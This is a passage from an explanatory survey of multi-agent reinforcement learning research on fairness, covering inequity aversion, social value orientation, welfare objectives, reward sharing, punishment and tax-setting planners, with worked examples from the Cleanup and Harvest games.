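With envy, the cooperators' distance behind the average, $(d-c)(1-x)$, is what leads to fines. Everyone loses something in proportion to it, but defectors lose more. If *h* is the difference between the two proportions, cooperating pays when

$$h\,(1-x) > 1$$

With *g* = 2, guilt supports cooperation only once more than half the group cooperates. Below that share, agents do better by defecting, and cooperation collapses. With *h* = 2, agents do better by cooperating as long as less than half the group cooperates, so cooperation can grow from zero and stops at half. The second result assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give reasons to expect this, such as the risk that another envious agent will retaliate, but they do not derive it.

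### Waste, exploitability and spite

Hughes and colleagues call cooperation through fines in Harvest grossly inefficient. The agents ate far more apples than ordinary learners did, but the fines took away much of the gain.

Guilt avoids this waste, but guilty agents are easy to exploit. If a selfish agent joins them, they clean the river while it eats the apples, and nothing in its reward makes it stop. This is exploitation if the baseline is an equal share. It is also why guilty agents have to make up most of the group. A developer that trains every agent can arrange this. But in a population where successful policies spread, selfish agents would probably earn more and become more common, so cooperation based on guilt would not be evolutionarily stable.

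Envy can also lead agents to destroy resources. In a small two-player game, Hughes and colleagues put each agent in a separate room with apples, twice as many in the left room as in the right. The agent on the right could press a button that removed all the apples the other had not yet collected. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so, while ordinary learners did not. The button made the outcome more equal only by making the richer agent poorer, which philosophers call levelling down. In another version, an agent with all the apples could hand over those it had not eaten, and guilty agents often did so even though it left them with fewer.

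### Whether a fixed cleaning crew is fair

The guilty agents' success in Cleanup depended on two of them doing most of the cleaning. Whether this is fair depends partly on how much those two got to eat. If they ate less than the others, they were exploited compared with an equal split, but not compared with what they would have had if nobody cleaned the river. If they ate as much as the others, they still did more of the work, but a measure based on returns doesn't include time spent cleaning.

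Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, apply a stricter standard. They object to methods in which harvesters pass part of their reward to cleaners, because the cleaners still never collect apples, which are what the game rewards. This objection is strong if the transfer is only a training signal, but weaker if cleaners can use what they receive, since they may then be as well off as harvesters.

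Agents can also be made to compare contributions. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents playing Cleanup lose reward mainly for having a lower reputation than their peers, and to a lesser degree when peers who contribute much less take advantage of their work. The main penalty therefore falls on an agent that contributes too little, even if it has not eaten more than the others.

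The period over which we compare agents also matters. Suppose two agents play many episodes, and in each one, one agent cleans while the other harvests every apple. The equality score is 0.5 in every episode, whether the agents swap roles each time or keep the same ones. If we score them over two episodes instead, swapping roles gives 1 and keeping them still gives 0.5. An average of single-episode scores therefore can't show whether the agents take turns or the same one always gets nothing.

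Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, address this with a ledger that carries each agent's estimated returns over from one episode to the next. An agent that has been ahead then gets less credit for further gains. They tested the ledger in Escape Room, where some agents have to pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others can leave. The same agents always took this loss without the ledger, but agents with the ledger shared the role.

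Mohamed and colleagues also identify a flaw in the traces. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low trace and counts as badly off, even though apples will soon grow for it. They therefore add an estimate of what each agent will earn next. They also drop Hughes and colleagues' assumption that agents can see one another's rewards. Instead, each agent learns to predict its own reward and estimates the others' rewards by applying that prediction to what it sees them do. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents of this kind produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. However, the most productive versions often left one agent with almost nothing.

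### Aiming for a particular division

Inequity aversion always pulls toward equal shares. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent its own target instead. They used social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how much weight a person gives to others' gains. They express the division between an agent and the rest of the group as an angle, with $\bar{r}_{-i}$ as the average reward of the others:

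$$\theta_i = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert \theta^{\text{SVO}}_i - \theta_i \rvert$$

The agent loses reward in proportion to the distance between the actual angle and its target, $\theta^{\text{SVO}}_i$. A target of 0° corresponds to all the reward going to the agent, 45° to equal shares, and 90° to all the reward going to the others.

In the example with three harvesters and two cleaners, each harvester has 10 and the others average 5, which gives an angle of 26.6°. Each cleaner has 0 and the others average 7.5, which gives 90°.

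| Target | Harvester's distance from it | Cleaner's distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 26.6° | 90° |
| 45° (equal shares) | 18.4° | 45° |
| 90° (altruistic) | 63.4° | 0° |

An altruistic agent aims to be the one that cleans while others eat the apples. A group of altruists therefore has too few agents willing to eat, rather than the usual shortage of cleaners.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total return, with the equality score in brackets.

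| Population | Harvest with patches | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The altruists produced a lot and divided it very unequally. Most supported the common good, while a few specialized in collecting apples. Agents aiming for equal shares did little better than selfish ones and earned almost nothing in Cleanup. That result may be partly due to tuning, since McKee and colleagues chose the weight *w* by testing altruistic populations and then used it for all the other populations.

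They conclude that diversity helps. In the patch game, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it earned 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed group with that average may have done well because of the average rather than the diversity. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations did only slightly better. A wider spread of targets was associated with higher median returns in the patch game when the average target was high, but they found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

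In the mixed Cleanup population that McKee and colleagues examined closely, agents with higher targets, which gave more weight to others, cleaned more and tended to receive less reward than the rest. Rewards across the population were still fairly equal.

### Equality through mutual defection

Populations may also contain agents with different moral rules. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, trained groups of 16 agents that chose partners for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The nine types included selfish agents, agents rewarded for the pair's total payoff, and agents rewarded for equality. In each population, eight agents were of one type and the other eight types had one member each.

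An equality-minded agent in this experiment gets a reward of

$$1 - \frac{\lvert r_i - r_j\rvert}{r_i + r_j}$$

The equality reward is 1 whether both players cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer mutual cooperation. Populations in which most agents valued equality had the most equal payoffs, but largely because both players defected. Where most agents valued the total payoff or cooperation itself, about 70% of agents cooperated, and payoffs were also fairly equal.

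Selfish agents unexpectedly cooperated nearly half the time when most of the population was equality-minded, more than in any other population. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality-minded agents' own cooperation rate of about 50%. That rate can't be the full explanation, because defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating against a partner that cooperates half the time regardless of what the other agent does. Another likely reason is that an agent must match its partner's move to achieve equality. Equality-minded agents see only their partner's last move, so they may cooperate with recent cooperators and defect against recent defectors, which would make cooperation worthwhile.

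Another type followed a rule against defecting on anyone who had cooperated in the previous round. These agents learned to choose known defectors as partners, because they could not break the rule with them. The defectors then exploited the rule-followers, who earned the least of all the types. The rule-followers still did well by their own reward, which counted only violations of the rule.

### When apples are worth less to some agents

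All these methods treat a difference in reward as a sign that someone is taking too much. Demir and colleagues tested what happens when the difference has another cause. They trained ten agents on Harvest and made each apple worth 0.5 to five of them and 1.5 to the other five. An agent in the first group therefore earns less than an agent in the second group that behaves identically.

Ordinary learners overharvested, and the low earners fired the beam more often. Adding inequity aversion made the low earners stop moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With half the population inactive, the apples lasted longer, which raised the high earners' sustainability score.

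The size of the envy penalty helps to explain this. With the settings that Demir and colleagues used (α = 3, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9), suppose every agent picks one apple every ten steps. A low earner then gets 0.05 per step from apples. Its trace averages about 0.46, compared with 1.38 for a high earner, and the envy penalty for being behind five high earners is at least 1.5 per step, some thirty times the reward from apples. A low earner would still do better to pick apples than to stand still, since each apple would narrow the gap. But it loses so much whatever it does that it probably fails to learn that picking apples helps.

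Social value orientation with a target of 45° failed in a different way. Low and high earners fired equally often, but high earners spent more time out of the game, from which Demir and colleagues infer that low earners aimed at high earners. A high earner removed for 25 steps collects nothing during that time, which makes the agents' shares more equal. The method was meant to encourage cooperation, but it gave low earners a reason to attack agents that might be harvesting with restraint.

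In the version where five agents were more powerful because they had a wider beam, inequity aversion raised returns overall but also widened the gap between those agents and the rest.

### Measuring each agent against its own range

The correction is based on the idea that an agent's reward is meaningful only relative to what that agent could have earned. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, and the first-time offender is the row player.

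| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **D** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the repeat offender defects while the other player cooperates, the offender gets −5 and its victim gets −3. Because the victim's raw payoff is higher, an inequity-averse reward would give the victim a guilt penalty and the offender an envy penalty. But −3 is the victim's worst possible payoff and −5 is the offender's best, so if each player's payoffs are rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the victim gets 0 and the offender gets 1.

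In the grid games, Demir and colleagues rescale the traces in the same way, using the lowest and highest values that each agent's own trace has reached so far:

$$\text{rescaled trace} = \frac{\text{current trace} - \text{lowest so far}}{\text{highest so far} - \text{lowest so far}}$$

The rescaled traces enter only the penalties, as Demir and colleagues point out, and the rewards that agents earn from apples stay the same.

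Each agent's penalties also get an extra weight, which is larger for agents with more influence on the environment. In Harvest, the inequity-averse version multiplies the penalties by 4 for low earners and by 6 for high earners, for both standard and wide-beam agents. Agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards. Instead, each agent observes how well the agents in view are doing and adopts their latest estimates for agents it can't see.

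With all three changes, both types of agents took part in harvesting. The low earners no longer singled out the high earners, and the difference between wide-beam and standard agents largely disappeared. Demir and colleagues compared all three changes combined with the original methods, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. In the inequity-averse version, the extra weights are also much larger than 1 for every agent, so the overall strength of the penalties changed along with their distribution.

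### Whether the correction accepts the initial inequality

After rescaling, high earners' advantage no longer counts as inequality, which removes the incentive to attack them. Suppose a low earner and a high earner divide 40 apples, with each apple worth 0.5 to the low earner and 1.5 to the high earner.

| Division | Apples (low, high) | Rewards (low, high) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 30, 10 | 15, 15 | 30 |
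| Equal apples | 20, 20 | 10, 30 | 40 |
| Everything to the high earner | 0, 40 | 0, 60 | 60 |

The original formula favours the first division, but if each agent's range is proportional to the value of its apples, the corrected formula favours the second, in which the high earner gets three times as much. Neither penalty applies to that difference, however long it lasts.

This may be the right answer if 0.5 and 1.5 are only different units, as when two people rate the same meal on different scales. Giving the agents equal numbers of apples would then treat them equally. But if the reward measures something that matters to the agents, such as money or energy, the correction leaves the initial inequality in place and only promotes cooperation within it. In the example of the prisoners, the comparison leaves out the five additional years, whether or not the earlier conviction was just.

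Demir and colleagues compare their approach to progressive taxation, in which people who earn more contribute more. The extra weights are somewhat similar, because they make advantaged agents more sensitive to gaps. But these gaps are between rescaled traces, and no reward moves from high earners to low ones. The designers also choose the weights by hand for each environment, so they need to know in advance which agents have the advantage. Nobody could have known this in the walled orchards of Perolat and colleagues, where all agents started with equal abilities.

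Rescaling also causes a problem when the inequality comes from exclusion, because an agent's range depends on what it has experienced. Suppose a territory holder's trace has varied between 0 and 10 and now stands at 8, while the trace of an agent it keeps out has varied between 0 and 1 and stands at 0.8. Both have a rescaled value of 0.8, so the formula treats them as equally well off, even if the excluded agent has never had access to the rich patch. Demir and colleagues did not test this case. In their experiments the ranges settled early in training, and with unequal apples they reflected the difference in rewards the designers had built in.

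### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruists in the experiments of McKee and colleagues produced a lot and shared it badly, while agents concerned only with equality can be content with equal poverty. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, posted in July 2026 but prepared for a conference in 2022, puts both concerns into one formula. For two agents with positive returns, it is

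$$u = \left(\alpha\, R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

In this formula, α is the weight an agent gives to its own return, and ρ sets its concern for equality. With ρ = 1, the utility is a weighted average of the two returns. As ρ falls, the smaller return counts for more. The table shows the utility for α = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, with and without a concern for equality.

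| Own return, other's return | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 25, 75 | 60 | 55.3 |
| 0, 100 | 70 | 16.8 |
| 100, 0 | 30 | 0.2 |

With ρ = 1, the agent does best by giving everything away. With ρ = 0.2, it still accepts a smaller share than the other agent, but an extreme sacrifice scores much lower than an even split. Unlike inequity aversion, the formula gives a low value to returns that are equal but small. If both agents get 10, the value is only 10. The formula uses future returns instead of a trace of past rewards, so it doesn't treat a cleaner as badly off just before its apples grow.

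Pairs of agents trained on a version of Cleanup in which half of all attempts to clean failed. An agent counted as a cleaner if it made at least 50 attempts per episode. Both agents were cleaners in nine runs out of ten with the combined formula, compared with two out of ten with inequity aversion. Pairs with the combined formula also shared the work more evenly, scoring 0.74 against 0.22 on a scale from 0, when one agent did all of it, to 1, and they earned more than twice as much reward. When cleaning always worked, both agents were cleaners in six runs out of ten with the combined formula and three with inequity aversion.

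More altruism in the formula led to more cleaning, up to a point. When agents gave almost no weight to their own return, rewards and work became very unequal, much as in the altruistic populations of McKee and colleagues. A stronger concern for equality spread the rewards and work more evenly without changing how much the pair cleaned.

In Harvest, the pairs with the combined formula collected 0.72 apples' worth of reward per step, compared with 0.43 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.49 for selfish ones. This comparison used a single random seed. Most of the improvement seems to have come from altruism, because selfish agents already had nearly equal returns. In groups of five, changing ρ made no significant difference until the experimenters set it to −10, and even then the agents did not entirely stop overharvesting.

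These agents all use the same formula and rarely fine free-riders. A selfish newcomer would therefore have partners that weight its return more than twice as heavily as their own, and little would stop it from leaving the cleaning to them.

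## Training agents on the welfare of the group

Envy and guilt penalties adjust an agent's reward by comparing it with the rewards of others. A designer can instead write a formula for how well the whole group is doing, which economists call a social welfare function, and train every agent to raise its value. Whether this prevents exploitation depends on the formula, on whether the agents learn the behavior it rewards, and on whether they keep behaving that way once they can pursue their own rewards again.

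### What the formulas reward

Let $V_i$ be the expected return of agent *i*. The table compares three common formulas on two possible outcomes for three agents, one with returns of 90, 5 and 5 and the other with returns of 30 each.

| Objective | Formula | 90, 5, 5 | 30, 30, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | $\sum_i V_i$ | 100 | 90 |
| Return of the worst-off | $\min_i V_i$ | 5 | 30 |
| Product of returns | $\prod_i V_i$ | 2,250 | 27,000 |

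The sum favours the unequal outcome because it contains 10 more units of return, regardless of which agents get them. The other two formulas favour the equal outcome. The product depends on proportional changes, so doubling one agent's return makes up for halving another's. Network engineers use the product to share capacity among users and call this objective proportional fairness. In practice they maximize the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which is highest at the same point.

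Maximizing the product still allows some inequality. If the agents use the unequal pattern in one episode out of 15 and the equal one otherwise, their average returns are 34, 28.3 and 28.3. The product rises slightly, to about 27,300, while the lowest return falls from 30 to 28.3.

All three formulas belong to one family with an adjustable fairness parameter. Papers usually write this parameter as α, but some also use α for an agent's degree of altruism. To keep them apart, κ stands for fairness below and *a* for altruism. The group maximizes the sum of $U_\kappa(V_i)$ over all agents, where

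$$U_\kappa(V) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{V^{1-\kappa}}{1-\kappa} & \kappa \neq 1 \\[2mm] \ln V & \kappa = 1 \end{cases}$$

With κ = 0 this is the sum of returns, and with κ = 1 it is equivalent to their product. As κ grows without limit, only the worst-off agent's return matters. In the example, the equal outcome scores higher once κ exceeds about 0.14. A small increase in an agent's return $V$ counts in proportion to $V^{-\kappa}$, so it counts 18 times as much for an agent with a return of 5 as for one with a return of 90 when κ = 1, and 324 times as much when κ = 2.

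These formulas also give different results when an apple is worth more to one agent than to another. In the earlier example, two agents divided 40 apples, worth 0.5 each to one agent and 1.5 each to the other. The sum is highest if the high earner gets every apple, and the return of the worst-off is highest if both get a reward of 15. The product is highest when each gets 20 apples, because multiplying one agent's returns by a constant changes the product by the same factor for every division, so the best division stays the same. Demir and colleagues needed estimates of each agent's range to reach that division. The high earner still gets three times the other agent's reward, as it does with their correction.

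The product of the agents' returns depends on where zero is set. It makes little sense when returns are negative, and a single return of zero makes the product zero however high the others are. Researchers therefore add a small constant to every return or subtract the lowest possible payoff.

### How a shared reward produces unequal roles

The simplest way to train agents to maximize the sum of their rewards is to give each agent that sum as its own reward. Agents then gain nothing by free-riding, since one that lets the river fill with waste loses as much as everyone else. But the agents can still settle into very unequal roles.

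One reason is that the sum may be highest when the roles are unequal. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, by Willis and colleagues, describes seven agents in Cleanup that shared part of their rewards. One became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and was rewarded only through its share of what the others picked. In Harvest, agents trained on the team's total would all have earned more if one had harvested alone while the other six waited in an empty corner. Those six would do well if the rewards were really shared, but would get nothing if the sharing existed only as a training signal.

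The other reason is that agents get weak credit for their own actions. Suppose six agents together collect between 50 and 70 apples per episode, depending on luck. A seventh agent tries a new route and picks two more apples than usual. It would learn from this improvement if it were rewarded for its own apples, but in the team's total, two extra apples are hard to tell apart from the ordinary variation. An agent that never learns to pick apples still receives the team's reward, and its attempts may get in the way of better harvesters, which teaches it to stay away from them. Researchers call agents that stop contributing for such reasons "lazy agents", although the cause is a failure of learning.

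Designers can give clearer credit by rewarding each agent with the difference between the team's return with it and without it. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, this difference reward uses only one of the orders of joining over which the Shapley value averages. In the two-player game of Cleanup used earlier to compare baselines, the cleaner's difference reward would be 180 and its Shapley value 130. The agent could learn from either that cleaning matters, but its return would still be 30, because credit assigned in training does not give it any more apples.

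### Summed and proportional objectives in Cleanup

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, compared the sum with the product in Cleanup. They trained seven agents, each with its own neural networks, for 300,000 steps. They limited episodes to 100 steps to see how starting positions affect learning. An agent that starts near the orchard has an early advantage over one that starts near the river.

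| Objective | Apples eaten by the group | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | about 40 | Two agents harvested; Gini coefficient near 0.8 |
| Product of returns | about 120 | All seven ate similar amounts; low Gini coefficient |

With seven agents, the Gini coefficient is 0.71 if two split all the apples equally and 0.86 if one eats everything, so a value near 0.8 is close to the maximum. The other five agents cleaned the river or did nothing. The cleaners were exploited relative to an equal split, while the idle agents only went without apples.

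The agents trained on the sum also did badly by their own objective. The other group reached a total of 120 apples, which would have scored three times as high on the sum as their own result. The experiment therefore shows that these agents failed to learn, rather than that the group gave up fairness to get more apples.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to weak credit assignment. Under the product of returns, each agent's training signal takes how much better or worse an action turned out for each member of the group, divides it by that member's expected return, and adds up the results. A gain of one apple counts for 1/40 if the member expects 40 apples and 1/2 if it expects 2. The best harvesters' gains therefore no longer dominate the signal, and the agents keep exploring while some member still has little.

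They also varied how much each agent cares about the others. An agent with altruism *a* maximizes

$$\log V_i + a \sum_{j \neq i} \log V_j$$

With *a* = 0 an agent considers only its own return, and with *a* = 1, or full altruism, all agents share one objective. In the main algorithm, the group ate the most apples with *a* = 0.7. Full altruism did worst in both apples and equality, although the Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. With *a* = 0.2 the harvest also dropped, because agents had less reason to clean. A second, noisier algorithm did best with *a* = 0.5. Full altruism probably does badly because it brings back some of the credit problem, whereas an agent that puts more weight on its own return can more easily tell whether it has picked an apple.

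There is no proof that the training converges to any equilibrium, or that the main algorithm, which replaces a term in a standard method, keeps that method's guarantees. Seven agents put little pressure on an orchard that regrows this fast, so the fair outcome has not been tested under real scarcity. Xu and colleagues also say that newer algorithms might do better on the summed objective.

### A method that provably converges

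Four months later, the same four researchers added a proof and a new comparison in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026). In their method, all agents maximize the fairness formula for a chosen κ, updating their policies one at a time in a random order. Each agent takes into account the changes that earlier agents have just made, and a penalty keeps it from moving far from its old policy. An agent can always choose to change nothing, so no round of updates lowers the objective. Since the objective has an upper limit, its value converges, and every set of policies that the process keeps returning to is a Nash equilibrium.

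This equilibrium differs from the usual one in that no agent can raise the *group's* objective, rather than its own payoff, by changing its strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the product of the two payoffs is 9 under mutual cooperation and falls to 0 if one agent defects, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the shared objective. But an agent maximizing only its own payoff would defect and get 4 instead of 3.

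The theorem does not guarantee a good outcome either. In versions of Cleanup where one agent cannot clean fast enough to make apples grow, a population in which nobody cleans can also satisfy the definition, because no agent can improve the group's result alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes this problem of getting all agents to select the same optimum as the difficulty that remains when they share one objective.

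The experiments used two practical versions of the algorithm, with κ set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5, in episodes of 500 steps. Xu and colleagues report the results as learning curves:

| Game | Apples eaten, compared with the summed objective | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Slightly more | Lower, and mostly lower still as κ rises |
| Cleanup | Hardly any difference | Lower as κ rises |

The summed and fair versions here both build on a method with convergence guarantees, which the algorithm used for both objectives in February lacked. With a better algorithm and longer episodes, agents trained on the sum ate nearly as many apples in Cleanup as agents trained on a fair objective, so most of the earlier gap between 40 and 120 apples probably came from how the agents learned. The difference in equality appeared in both papers.

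The method from February, which has no proof, still did better than the new one in Cleanup and matched one of its two versions in Harvest. The new method's proof covers an idealized algorithm with positive rewards, and the practical versions assume that agents can see the whole state of the game. Training also became unstable when κ was above 1, because the objective then depends mostly on the agents that are doing worst. If one of them fails to explore, the signal becomes erratic for the whole group, so giving the worst-off more weight can make learning harder for every agent, including them.

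### Searching for unfair episodes

An average Gini coefficient can hide episodes in which one agent gets almost nothing. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for such episodes in policies that have finished training. They use Jain's fairness index, which for returns $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i x_i^2}$$

The score is 1 when all agents get the same return and 1/N when one of N agents gets everything. Returns of 90, 5 and 5 score 0.41. An episode counts as a failure if it scores at or below a threshold, which is 0.8 in two of the three test games. In the third, a foraging game, the threshold is 0.67, the score when one agent gets nothing and the other two share equally.

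The evolutionary search starts from ordinary episodes and keeps those that seem most likely to lead to unfair ones. It then returns to a moment in one of them, slightly changes the agents' positions and speeds, and runs the policy from there. A separate model predicts how fair a candidate will be. The search also favours moments when the policy gives similar probabilities to different actions, since a small change can then alter which agent gets the reward.

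With equal budgets, the search found far more failures than random testing. In a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks, it found 1,055 unfair episodes in a team-trained policy, while random testing found 96. In a chase with three predators, the counts were 1,931 and 433. Policies trained with credit divided among the team's members had fewer failures than policies trained without this division. The difference was clear in the chase but slight in the landmark task.

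These counts do not give the rate of unfairness in normal play, because the search is designed to find failures and creates situations that might rarely occur. Wang and Xie also set the thresholds so that failures would be clear but not too common. An unfair episode is not necessarily part of an unfair pattern, since a different agent may lose out each time. Wang and Xie did not test policies trained on a fairness objective, so it is still an open question whether such policies fail less often under this kind of search.

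### When agents are selfish again

A designer who controls every agent can keep training them on a shared objective. Otherwise, agents may go on learning from their own rewards, or their owners may replace them. Xu and colleagues did not switch trained agents back to their own rewards in their experiments, but there is indirect evidence about what would happen.

Willis and colleagues compared two kinds of policies for Harvest, a restrained kind trained with shared rewards and a greedy kind trained without them. They scored each agent only on the apples it picked itself. An agent scored higher with the greedy policy, no matter how many of the others used the restrained one. So agents in a cooperative Harvest population would probably stop cooperating if they started learning from rewards for only the apples they picked themselves.

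A single selfish or faulty agent can spoil an efficient outcome. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study agents that know only their own actions and payoffs. In the learning rule they examine, a contented agent repeats its action. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontented and acts at random until it settles again, which is more likely when its payoff is high. An agent that does badly therefore disturbs the others. In a broad class of games, the group in the long run nearly always plays the combination of actions with the highest total payoff.

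Suppose one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma always cooperates. The other still follows the rule meant to maximize the group's welfare, but it ends up defecting, because the rule depends on victims reacting to exploitation and this one never does. The defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 0.5.

An agent can also gain by changing the rule. By adjusting one parameter, it can make the group behave as if its own payoff counted for more than the others' in the sum. The result isn't always unfair. In the example with three agents, if the second agent's payoff counts double, the weighted sum is 105 for payoffs of 90, 5 and 5, and 120 for payoffs of 30 each, so the group would move to the equal outcome. But the deviating agent gains whether or not the result is fair, so every owner has a reason to change the rule in favor of their own agent.

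Shah and Marden prove that for any learning rule that leads such agents to the highest total, there is a game in which some player benefits from switching to a different rule. They suggest that a robust solution may need communication or coordination.

### How much reward agents have to exchange

Agents could coordinate by agreeing in advance to share their rewards. In the scheme of Willis and colleagues, each of *n* agents keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

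$$R_i' = s\,R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

With *s* = 1 nothing changes hands, and with *s* = 1/*n* everyone has the same reward. The question is how much the agents can keep and still prefer to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the answer is three quarters. With *s* = 0.75, the payoffs become:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

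Each player's payoff now depends only on what the other does. If the players keep less than 75%, cooperating is better than defecting whatever the other player chooses. If the temptation to defect were 5 instead of 4, they could keep at most 60%.

Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, measured the same thing in another way. They add the group's total payoff to each player's own, multiplied by a weight, and find the smallest weight that makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium:

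$$\frac{T-R}{2R-T}$$

when T > R, and 0 otherwise. For the first game this is 1/2, which means that the other player's payoff counts a third as much as one's own, just as it does when each player keeps 75%. The required weight grows without limit as T approaches 2R. In a Stag Hunt it is zero, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, although the players may still fail to reach it.

Grid games have no payoff table, so Willis and colleagues estimated the threshold by training agents. They started with seven agents trained without any reward exchange, which had stripped the orchard in Harvest. They then reduced *s* in steps and looked for the point where the group's total reward was close to its highest. In Harvest, the average total was 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. In Cleanup, the best result came at 25%. Agents therefore had to value another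 agent's apple about 40% as much as their own in Harvest, and half as much in Cleanup. These estimates come from five training runs and could change with longer training.

Agents at the threshold also did somewhat better than agents with a fully shared reward. Partial altruism likewise beat full altruism in Cleanup, and both groups of researchers point to the clearer credit that agents get for their own apples.

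An exchange of this kind resolves the dilemma only while it lasts, so something has to hold the agents to the agreement. An agent that stopped giving but kept receiving would do better, as in Chelărescu's experiments, where the giver learned to give less once its partner was cooperating.

### Enforcing an objective by punishment

Punishment is one way to do that. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a working draft from 2020, Clifton and Riché consider two parties that each send a learning agent to act for them in an unknown environment. The parties play a game in which each party's move is its choice of learning algorithm. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither party can do better by switching to a different one. This is a stricter test than whether the agents' final policies are in equilibrium, because a party might still gain by sending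 an agent that learns differently.

Clifton and Riché's construction divides time into blocks. If an agent's counterpart followed the agreed algorithm throughout the last block, the agent spends the next one learning and playing the policies that maximize a chosen welfare function. If the counterpart deviated, the agent spends the next block holding the counterpart's payoff down, then returns to cooperation. They prove that this is a learning equilibrium if each agent can check whether the other's actions fit the algorithm, punishment leaves each agent worse off than cooperation, and several technical conditions hold.

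In practice, an agent usually has to infer from behaviour whether its partner is cooperating. The agents in this study used a statistical test that compares how well the partner's moves fit a cooperative learner and an unrestricted one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, pairs of these agents learned to cooperate. Against a naive learner, they punished their partner and both sides did badly. In the Coin Game, the punisher got very low payoffs. The test needed careful tuning, because a partner that took a different but equally good route to its coin could look like a defector.

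With more than two agents, the others can punish a deviator as a group. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) treats them as one opponent that tries to minimize the deviator's reward, and calculates how much the deviator could still get.

Punishment makes an objective stable but not necessarily fair, since the same threat can enforce a very unequal split as well as an equal one. The proof by Clifton and Riché works for any welfare function whose best outcome gives each player more than it would get under punishment. The five-round plan described earlier, in which Row gets three times as much as Column, relies on a similar threat.

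Training agents on the welfare of the group can also turn a disagreement about fairness into a conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) examines agents that punish defection and may have different welfare functions, including the sum of payoffs and the sum with a penalty for inequality. Suppose two agents can reach payoffs of either 6 and 3 or 4 and 4. An agent that maximizes the sum expects its partner to help reach the first outcome, while an agent that penalizes inequality heavily expects help reaching the second. Each could see the other's idea of cooperation as defection and punish it, leaving both worse off than under either plan.

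### Planners that tax and allocate

A designer can also leave the agents selfish and train a separate planner to change their incentives. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020. In their simulated economy, agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The planner sets the income tax rates and divides the revenue equally among the agents, which keep adapting to the taxes.

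The planner's reward was the total income multiplied by an equality score, a version of one minus the Gini coefficient that falls to 0 when one agent has everything. Incomes of 90, 5 and 5 score 15, while incomes of 30 each score 90. The planner's learned taxes scored 16% higher than taxes based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The agents learned to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low income.

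In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tested a planner with human players. Four players with unequal starting funds decided how much to put into a common pot. The pot grew, and the planner divided it. The researchers had built simulated players from records of human play and trained the planner to win their votes. The resulting rule rewarded players for the fraction of their funds that they put in, so a poor player who gave everything did better than a rich one who gave the same amount. New groups of human players preferred this rule to several standard ones, including equal division.

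A 2025 study by Koster and colleagues used a shared resource that could run out. The planner handed out resources, and players decided how much to put back into the pool. Although the planner's only objective this time was the players' total return, it learned to divide resources roughly equally and to give more when the pool was full. Players who put back little received less for a while but could win back their share, which agents with a bad reputation in Wu and Silva's Harvest may have been unable to do.

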